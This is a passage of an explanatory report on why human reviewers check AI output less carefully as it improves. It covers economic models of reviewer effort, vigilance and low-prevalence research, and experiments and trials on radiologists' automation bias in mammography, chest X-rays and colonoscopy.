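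In a model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people keep up full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, and then their effort drops abruptly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a similar choice between accepting a recommendation and working out the answer alone. A person who would be right 85% of the time may rationally accept the advice of a system that is right 80% of the time, if saving the effort matters more to them than losing five percentage points of accuracy.

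The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three things a rational employer might do instead of paying ever larger rewards: delay adopting advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last option would make sense for an employer facing the conditions in the first two rows of the table.

### When AI makes minimal work easier

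In Bastani and Cachon's account, motivating people costs more because the AI makes fewer errors. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists, find a similar problem even if minimal work fails as often as before. They assume that AI makes all work easier, but minimal work most of all. With AI, a passable report takes almost no effort, but making sure it is right takes nearly as much as before.

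In their model, careful work always succeeds and minimal work succeeds with probability q. Careful work costs the worker cH in effort, and minimal work costs cL. The firm sees only the result and cannot fine the worker for a bad one. To make careful work the better choice, it must pay for a good result at least

(cH − cL) / (1 − q)

This has the same form as the payment formula above. The numerator is the extra effort careful work requires, and the denominator is the chance that this effort changes the result.

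Suppose a good result is worth $80 to the firm and that minimal work succeeds 80% of the time. Careful work costs the worker $10 in effort, minimal work costs $6, and the worker could be $5 better off in another job. The firm pays (10 − 6)/0.2, or $20, for a good result and keeps $60. The worker is $10 better off after subtracting the effort.

AI then reduces the cost of the worker's effort to $9 for careful work and $3 for minimal work. The payment needed to get careful work rises to $30, which would leave the firm with $50. The firm does better to pay a flat wage of $8, accept minimal work, and keep $56 on average. The worker gains $5 after subtracting the cost of effort from the wage. Although AI made both kinds of work easier, the firm is $4 worse off than before and the worker is $5 worse off. The firm might want to forbid the AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that people can use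 chatbots at work without their employer noticing.

They call the resulting positions "bad jobs", with low pay, little discretion and no expectation of care. Applied to review, this suggests that a firm may decide to stop paying for thorough checking. A reviewer who glances at each output would then be doing the job as the firm designed it.

### Pay, pride and liability

These models assume that the employer cannot see effort. If the firm in the example could make careful work a condition of employment, it would pay $15 before AI and $14 afterwards, and AI would raise its profit by a dollar. Some checking leaves evidence, such as a list of the records a reviewer opened. Searching an image leaves much less. An employer can time how long a radiologist displays a mammogram, but cannot measure how closely they look at it. Such records can also mislead, as Bainbridge's operators copied numbers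 into a log without noticing them.

The models also leave out professional pride. Suppose a reviewer values catching an error as much as receiving $1,000. With the same e and d as before, that reviewer needs no reward until the AI's error rate falls below 0.125%. Pride means the paradox appears only at lower error rates, and for a strongly motivated reviewer those may be lower than any current system reaches. The Wharton summary asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that is a conclusion from theory.

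Liability changes the employer's cost more. Yin and colleagues and Fahn and colleagues assume that pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can only reward good results. If the reviewer had to pay $250 for each missed error, at a 0.5% error rate, a careful reviewer would miss one error in 1,000 outputs and lose 25 cents per output on average. The employer could cover that loss and the reviewer's effort for $1.25 per output, instead of almost $250. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer is in a somewhat similar position, though that fear is also a reason to recall more healthy women.

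In the earlier example of 1,000 women, the software left about one visible cancer among 960 unflagged mammograms. Under the same assumptions about effort and detection, a correct reading of each of those would have to earn about $1,200 to justify a careful search. No screening programme pays close to that, so if radiologists do search unflagged mammograms carefully, they must do so for other reasons, such as training, habit, conscience or fear of blame. The paradox applies more directly to people who label data for a fee, the main application Yin and colleagues have in mind. Their experiments simulate rational labellers, so they don't show whether real ones slacken as the theory predicts.

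### Attention when errors are rare

People also miss things they are trying to find. Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long, uneventful watch the vigilance decrement. In the classic demonstration, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these after the first half-hour, which is consistent with the limit Bainbridge gave for watching a plant.

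*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the pointer's jump in Mackworth's task is over in a moment, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A tired radiologist can therefore look again. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite evidence that the vigilance decrement may not occur in clinical mammography, perhaps because finding cancers is motivating in itself. Colonoscopy is closer to Mackworth's task because a growth on live video can move out of view.

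People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long session. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment that Kunar and colleagues describe, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it was there. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At those rates, someone searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

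Wolfe and Van Wert attributed the effect to two changes in how people search. When targets are rare, people give up on each image sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same, but requiring stronger evidence leads to more misses and fewer false alarms.

A person reviewing an AI system is looking for its errors, which become rarer as the system improves. In the example of 1,000 women, about 1% of the mammograms a radiologist reads without software contain a visible cancer. With software, about one in five flagged mammograms contains a cancer, but only about one in a thousand of the rest does. If the effect carries over, the radiologist should become more inclined to see cancer where the software has marked something and more likely to miss it elsewhere. Higher pay would not necessarily prevent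 this.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds wander. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in half of the displays for 33 people and in 10% for the other 27. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

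This is some of the best evidence that lapses are more than a deliberate saving of effort, but the researchers varied how often the T appeared, not how often people's minds wandered, and they relied on people's own reports. Searching for letters is also duller than looking for cancer. The results don't fully match the older explanation that people give up early, either. People whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that no target was there, while people who give up early should take less time. Mind wandering and giving up early may both happen in the same session.

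Motivation affects how many rare targets people miss. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass that the researchers had added. The researchers falsely told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms and became no better at telling cancers from normal tissue. Telling people that they were doing better than average made no difference.

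In further experiments, signing a pledge to do their best helped people find rare letters but not rare cancers, whereas emphasising the medical importance of the search reduced the number of cancers they missed. Each condition had only about 20 participants, so the difference between the two results may not be reliable. Radiologists presumably already know how important the search is, so emphasising it would probably help them less.

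Rewards also help in part. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, but a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward. This comes close to testing whether people miss rare targets because they are saving effort or because of lapses. If they were only saving effort, a large enough reward could have made up for rarity, but rewards in psychology laboratories are small, so the result doesn't rule that explanation out. Kunar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to remove the effect of rarity by making people respond more slowly failed, which suggests that extra time does little unless people use it to search.

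The low-prevalence effect probably comes partly from saving effort and partly from lapses. Giving up sooner on an image is reasonable if targets are very rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. In cancer screening a miss is usually far worse, so giving up sooner does harm.

### Whether responsibility feels shared

A person who checks an AI system's work may feel less responsible for the result than someone working alone. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured this sense of responsibility in a simulated task. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into difficulty, such as bad weather, and handed control to the participant, who had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options.

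The screen always displayed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure before answering questions about who was responsible.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Those with one action also felt that they had less influence over the crash and less understanding of it. They made better decisions in the first nine videos, as one would expect when the AI had removed every wrong answer, and they decided faster. They could have refused the remaining action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions.

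Removing four of the six actions had no detectable effect on how responsible people felt, provided that they still had a choice. This counts against the idea that any help from AI makes people feel less responsible. A radiologist who can overrule the software still has a choice, but an office worker who can only click "approve", or who has no time to do anything else, is closer to the group with one action. That group may have been right to feel less responsible, because they could do almost nothing to prevent the crash.

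But this is only indirect evidence about checking, because Faas and colleagues asked how responsible people felt and did not measure how hard they looked for errors. All participants supervised an autonomous drone, so the experiment can't show whether people feel less responsible with an AI than without one. The simulated AI was equally accurate for every group, so the experiment also can't show whether a better system takes over more of the responsibility. The paper's abstract reports no change in participants' view of the AI's responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

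Of the three explanations, shared responsibility has the least evidence as a cause of reduced checking. The low-prevalence effect has the most evidence, from many experiments, though most of them studied people searching without AI. Economy of effort has the clearest theory and probably matters wherever reviewers have little personal stake in the result.

### When checking less is the right choice

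A reviewer who checks less may be making good use of the system. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. With a better AI system, each project needs less human effort to succeed, so the worker can take on more of them. Total output rises as the system improves if the worker judges its ability correctly, but it can fall over some range of improvement if the worker overrates the system and so withdraws too much effort from each project.

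This result is more optimistic than the earlier table, in which a reviewer who knew the true error rate still let more errors through when the system improved. That reviewer worked less, whereas Qi and Wang's worker spends the saved effort on further projects. Qi and Wang also measure the total number of successful projects, so a higher failure rate can be acceptable if enough additional projects succeed. That trade may suit an office. A screening programme, however, invites a fixed number of women and gains nothing from reading each mammogram less well, unless the saved effort goes to the mammograms that need it.

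The strongest reason for checking less is that reviewers can move effort from safe cases to risky ones. Suppose again that half of 1,000 drafts have a 19% error rate and half have a 1% rate, and that a check catches 80% of errors. A reviewer who checks every draft lets 20 errors through, while one who checks only the risky half lets 24 through and does half the work.

Motivating a reviewer also costs less when the reviewer knows which drafts are risky. If each check takes $1 worth of effort, a reviewer who can't tell the drafts apart needs a reward of $12.50 per correct result, or about $12,250 for all 1,000 drafts. One who knows which drafts are risky needs about $6.60 per correct result among those and nothing for the rest, or roughly $3,200 in total. This is why the Wharton summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, even over systems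 that are more uniformly reliable.

People already seem to shift their effort in roughly this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI system made a confident prediction. Under the best policy in their study, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. Once the cases were divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. On this evidence, reduced effort on the cases where the AI is confident is a sign that those cases may not need a human reviewer.

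However, all of this depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its errors, and Chatrath and colleagues found that this varies widely among systems with similar accuracy. If the confidence scores in the example were unrelated to the system's errors, the half that the reviewer skipped would contain as many errors as the half they checked, and 60 errors would go unnoticed instead of 24 for the same amount of work.

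## How radiologists and endoscopists search when AI is present

Radiologists who use AI still read most cases, but they may look less closely at those the AI labels as safe. Researchers have tested this by tracking readers' eye movements, and by showing them incorrect AI output and counting how often they accepted it.

### The Nottingham experiment

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, Radiology, July 2026), a University of Nottingham study, is one of the most direct tests of how AI affects the way readers search. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system that outlines suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The software displayed every outline that scored 10 or more.

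The team deliberately included many mammograms that the AI had misread. Of the 60 mammograms, 40 showed cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of those cancers. The other 20 were normal, but the AI had marked something on 14 of them. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) when they read alone to 39% (five or six) when they used the AI.

This is a fall of 32 percentage points. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, understates the difference by reporting that unassisted radiologists had a "32 percent higher" sensitivity. Their sensitivity was 82% higher, which means that readers with AI found 45% fewer of these cancers.

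Readers did better with AI on the 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly called normal, rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the software, they would have recalled all of these women. Its low scores may instead have reassured them about tissue that would otherwise have worried them. AuntMinnie reproduces one of the normal mammograms, on which the AI outlined three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and only two did so with AI.

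Every reader worked without AI first, so part of the result could be due to readers generally becoming less willing to recall women by the second session. That change would have raised specificity and lowered sensitivity even without AI. But recalls fell by 32 percentage points among the women whose cancers the AI had missed, compared with 18 among the healthy women, so a general change probably doesn't explain all of the lost sensitivity.

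Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers, one with an earlier generation of detection software and one without. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using the software said that cancer was present, compared with 46% of the readers without it.

### Whether less looking explains the loss

With AI, the Nottingham readers' fixation rate (how often their gaze rested on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second on the mammograms with missed cancers. Taib and colleagues conclude that reduced search effort and fewer pauses led to undetected lesions, in a passage that Hall quotes. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, also considers the mechanism explained by the eye-tracking data in his commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

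The change in gaze seems too small to explain a fall in detection from 71% to 39% of cancers. In a 25-second reading, it amounts to about 11 fixations instead of 12. The search formula used earlier for checking drafts gives a rough estimate of how much this should reduce detection. If a certain amount of search finds 71% of the cancers, 6% less search should find about 69%. Readers would have to cut their search by 60% to find only 39%.

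Taib and colleagues report that each fixation also became slightly shorter for the false alarms, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, while AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers. Even if it applied to the missed cancers, the formula would still predict a sensitivity of about 67%.

However, the formula treats every moment of looking as equally useful. A reader could miss a tumour by skipping only the one or two glances that would have landed on it, and the average would barely change. Readers may also have finished sooner, which would not show up in a rate per second. The gaze data are therefore compatible with a harmful reduction in search but don't demonstrate one.

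People can also look at something without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Similarly, a radiologist focused on the AI's outlines might fail to notice an unmarked tumour in plain view, and this would hardly change the number of fixations.

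Taib and colleagues also report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. The readers could not have known in advance which output was wrong, so they must have been responding to the marks or to the images. A normal mammogram with no marks looks much like one with an unmarked cancer, so readers who relax when they see no marks should relax on both. But the test contained only six normal mammograms without marks, too few to show whether they did.

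### Narrower search with better results

Radiologists can search less of an image without becoming less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions, with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, a commercial system that rates the risk of the whole examination and can mark suspicious areas. The mammograms came from 75 women with cancer and 75 without, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*.

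*Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study from July 2025, reports that the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without, a relative fall of about 14%. With AI, they looked at the lesions for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their gaze did not reach them any sooner. Accuracy, measured by AUC, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. Sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly, so the evidence that AI helped radiologists rank the women is clearer than the evidence that it helped them decide whom to recall.

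The average reading time was about the same with AI (30.8 seconds) as without it (29.4 seconds). But radiologists read faster than before when the AI rated an examination low-risk, and more slowly when it rated the risk as medium or high. The faster reading of low-risk examinations is some of the best evidence for a safety-net effect, though it is also what a sensible radiologist would do with a reliable system. Whether it does harm depends on how many cancers the AI rates as low-risk, and on whether a few more seconds would have found them.

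The radiologists tended to look over more of the breast before they switched on the AI's marks, then concentrated on the marked areas. This may have protected them. Gommers and colleagues found no significant change in how often radiologists failed to look at a cancer, failed to recognise it or wrongly dismissed it. This is only mildly reassuring, because their results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and the Nottingham loss appeared only where the AI was wrong.

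It is unclear how far these patterns extend to other images. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a nodule or mass. The researchers set the AI's on-screen boxes to be right about 80% of the time, both on X-rays with a nodule and on those without. The study's 2025 preprint concludes that the boxes affected reading time and how much of the lungs the radiologists looked at, and that responses to AI marks vary between types of imaging.

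### Eye movements in colonoscopy videos

Troya, Fitting and colleagues ran a similar test with colonoscopy videos in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022). Ten novices and 11 experienced endoscopy staff watched 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe boxes and once without. Some participants started with the boxes and others without, so session order is less of a problem than in the Nottingham experiment. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained none, but the software raised false alarms in all 12.

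The median distance participants' eyes travelled fell by 6.5% with the AI's boxes, from 249 cm to 233 cm. In the videos without polyps, it fell by about 11%, from 369 cm to 330 cm. These videos are the better test of search because participants had no polyp to fix their eyes on. Troya and colleagues suggest that people kept their gaze still because they were waiting for a box to appear.

Participants moved their eyes less with the software, but this did no measurable harm to detection, as they found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without it. Because they found nearly all the polyps without help, the experiment could not have shown an improvement. It also did not include a set of polyps chosen because the software had missed them, so it can't show what happens when the software fails.

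Participants also mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp more often with the software, in a median of six videos compared with four without it. Their speed barely changed, possibly because they stopped to check each box the software drew. The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to mark a polyp, while participants took 2.90 seconds with it and 2.97 without it.

Watching a video also leaves out the work of steering the camera. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* notes that endoscopists miss growths either because they never expose that part of the bowel wall to the camera or because they fail to recognise a growth in view. Participants watching a recording can only make the second mistake. An endoscopist who relies on CADe might also steer less carefully, and the software cannot mark a growth that the camera never shows.

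### Reduced search and deference

A radiologist can miss a cancer that the software left unmarked by not looking carefully enough, which is reduced search. A radiologist can also notice the cancer but dismiss it as harmless because the software did not mark it, which is deference. Both are forms of automation bias, but only reduced search is a safety-net effect. Making radiologists look longer does little to correct deference, because they have already seen the cancer.

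Eye tracking can only partly show why a radiologist using AI missed a disease. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* distinguishes between failing to examine the affected area, examining it without recognising the disease, and reasoning wrongly about what was seen. An eye tracker can detect the first kind of error. But if a radiologist looks at a tumour for two seconds and then calls the mammogram normal, the recording looks the same whether the radiologist failed to recognise the tumour or deferred to the AI.

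To separate deference from changes in search, it works better to have radiologists finish their own reading before they see the AI's result. The result cannot then have affected their search, so anyone who switches to a wrong answer is deferring to the AI. Pesapane and colleagues tried both orders in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and finally with the AI and heat maps of the areas that had influenced its result, in sessions at least a month apart.

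The AI rated each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard system radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the AI's rating by one category, making it wrong but plausible. When radiologists saw the wrong rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after making their own assessment, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

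On these figures, deference alone can produce nearly all of the harm. Reduced search may also matter, because with so few readings the true difference between the two orders could be as large as about 12 percentage points. The task also makes deference more likely, since a radiologist who has found a lump may easily be unsure which of two neighbouring categories it belongs in, and so be open to advice. Deciding whether a lump is present depends more on search.

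With heat maps, both rates fell by roughly half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists always saw the heat maps in the third session, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may have contributed to the drop.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong ratings had large effects. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with BI-RADS ratings that they said came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

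| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps compare readings made with right and wrong AI ratings, so they don't measure how much harm the AI did relative to reading without it. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without AI. The difference between the groups is more informative because all of them received the same wrong ratings, and the very experienced radiologists resisted them best. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a rating that was too high.

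Another experiment from 2023 tested whether radiologists defer more to AI when a record of its result will be kept. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, in four sessions. In the first session they worked without AI. In the others they saw a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label that they believed came from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen the labels. The experimenters deliberately mislabeled four cancers as "Normal" and eight healthy patients as "Abnormal".

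| Condition | Cancers missed when the label was wrong | False alarms when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result than when they believed the hospital would delete it. The label and the X-ray were the same in both conditions, which suggests that some radiologists went along with the AI because they did not want a record of having overruled it. Radiologists also missed more cancers when they believed the result would be kept, but that difference could be due to chance. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 readings. The boxes came last in every case, so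 the improvement in the bottom row may again reflect practice.

Unlike the Nottingham readers, these radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI wrongly flagged disease. The difference may come from how the software presented its findings, because the word "Abnormal" gives a radiologist less reason for doubt than an outline with a score of 10 out of 100.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

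People may also trust an AI system less than they should. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiological societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting useful information from software. The largest experiment on how radiologists use AI found something similar. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid or recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays drawn from 324 patients. In different experimental conditions, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. The AI gave the probability of each disease but did not mark the image.

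The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions did influence them, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. They also worked about 4% more slowly with the AI, so they were not using it to save time.

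To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. They worked with odds, in which a probability of 30% becomes 3 to 7, or 0.43. In the model that best fits the data,

reported odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction, taken by itself, should change the odds of disease. A small exponent means the evidence has little effect. With an exponent of 0.26, a prediction that should raise the odds tenfold raises them only 1.8-fold. Radiologists thus gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement.

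They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate raises the odds of disease 3.9-fold from the 10% starting point. The formula then gives a reported estimate of about 40%, but it should have stayed at 30% because the AI added no new information.

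This second mistake explains how an accurate AI system can make radiologists' diagnoses worse. In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped radiologists when they confidently ruled out a disease but did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement assigns most cases to either a radiologist or the AI working alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases could go to a radiologist using AI.

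A chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy did not change the effect of the AI, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem. The radiologists' experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, whereas Dratsch and colleagues found that experience protected people from wrong ratings. About 48% of radiologists did better with AI on average, so the flat overall result combines gains for some with losses for others.

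These findings are more compatible with the evidence of deference than they first appear. Agarwal and colleagues measured the weight that radiologists gave the AI across all cases, whereas the other experiments concentrated on cases in which it was wrong. A radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves will benefit too little when it is right, but will still do worse when it is wrong. The experiment provides less evidence about reduced search, because the researchers did not track the radiologists' eyes and the AI put no marks on the image that could have drawn their attention away from other areas.

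### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

These experiments contain far more disease and far more AI errors than radiologists meet in practice. For comparison, the bottom row of the table below uses the earlier example of 1,000 women, in which the software misses about one visible cancer and raises about 31 false alarms.

| Setting | Cases with cancer | Cases where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
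| Nottingham experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 50% | 30% deliberately altered |
| Chest X-ray experiment of 2023 | 50% | 13% |
| Screening example | about 1% with visible signs | about 3% |

When a set of cases contains many AI errors, sensible reliance on the AI can look like carelessness. In the screening example, the software leaves a tenth of visible cancers unmarked but nearly all healthy women unmarked, so a missing mark is good evidence that the woman is healthy. A radiologist who put the probability of cancer at 10% should lower it to about 1% if the software marks nothing, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. In the Nottingham set, by contrast, the software missed 35% of the cancers and correctly left 30% of the healthy women unmarked. A missing mark was therefore almost no evidence either way, and readers who relied on it as they reasonably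 might in practice would have missed cancers.

Even a perfectly rational reader would do worse with AI on cases chosen because the AI got them wrong. The Nottingham experiment can show that wrong AI output does harm, but not that readers trust the AI too much overall. Judging that also requires counting the cancers readers find because of the AI.

According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues present their experiment as showing the direction of the bias, not how often it occurs in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, makes a similar point about Dratsch and colleagues' figures, partly because the AI system was simulated.

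The effect may not be weaker in practice. Radiologists have far more reason to trust a real system that is right about 97% of the time than one that is wrong half the time. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a system performing well might overlook a change after a software update. The low-prevalence effect would also tend to make radiologists miss more cancers. The Nottingham readers knew little about working with AI, and it is unclear whether experience would make them more sceptical or more trusting.

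Other differences would probably make the effect smaller in a clinic. Radiologists there have strong reasons to be careful, whereas in a laboratory they know that their mistakes won't harm any patient. Double reading would also catch some of the missed cancers, though fewer if both radiologists see the same AI output.

Because AI errors are rare, they do much less total harm, even if each one is just as misleading in practice. If the Nottingham rates apply to the example of 1,000 women, and the whole programme counts as one reader, the AI misses about 0.96 of the 9.6 visible cancers. Of those 0.96 cancers, the reader finds 0.68 without AI and 0.37 with it. The loss is about 0.31, or roughly one extra missed cancer for every 3,300 women.

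The gain from AI is also small. Without AI, the reader misses 0.6 visible cancers per 1,000 women, and in this example the AI marks about 0.32 of them. A reader who acted on all of those marks would only just make up for the cancers lost by relying on the AI elsewhere. If the AI missed one visible cancer in 20 instead of one in ten, the loss would fall to about 0.15 and the possible gain would rise to 0.46. The reader could then find up to 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it, even if they were still just as easily misled when the AI was wrong.

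## Whether screening with AI finds more disease

A radiologist who relies on AI may miss more of the cancers the AI overlooks and still find more cancers in total. If the AI flags a share s of all cancers, the change in the radiologist's sensitivity is

s × gain − (1 − s) × loss

Suppose, as in the Nottingham experiment, that using AI makes a radiologist 5 percentage points more likely to find a cancer the AI flags and 32 points less likely to find one it doesn't. The AI must then flag more than about 86% of cancers (32/37) for the radiologist to find more cancers with it than without it.

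| Cancers the AI flags | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Net change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.4 | −2.4 |
| 86.5% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.2 | +1.3 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 1.6 | +3.2 |

This is an illustration, because the 5-point gain is assumed and the 32 points come from a test set with far more AI errors than usual. With a gain of 10 points, the AI would need to flag 76% of cancers, and with a gain of 2 points, 94%. The gain is also limited, because a radiologist who already finds 95% of the flagged cancers without AI can't improve by more than 5 points.

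Some commercial systems are close to the break-even point. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an older version of one model gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. With three screen-detected cancers for each interval cancer, as in England, the newer version would give its top score to about 81% of all cancers, and the net effect on detection would be negative.

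That calculation is too pessimistic because it applies the 32-point loss to cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway. Many interval cancers left no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months, so it counted many cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. Google's system flagged 54.1% of them, while the first human reader found only 43.7%. An AI system can therefore flag far fewer than 86% of cancers and still be useful. Nobody knows the true gain and loss in practice, so counting cancers in real screening programmes gives better evidence.

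### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden took part. After each woman had her mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to have it read with AI or by ordinary double reading without AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the 16 radiologists did. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

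In the AI group, the risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the AI's marks only after finishing their own reading. The marks therefore shouldn't have narrowed their first search, although the score could have affected how carefully they looked.

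The researchers wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores, few of whom have cancer, and more inclined to recall those with high scores. A radiologist who became less suspicious of a low-risk mammogram was therefore partly doing what the researchers intended.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
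| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). With AI, they also did 44.2% fewer readings and raised only seven more false alarms.

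The radiologists also often overruled the AI when it rated a mammogram as high-risk. They had instructions to recall women with the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110.

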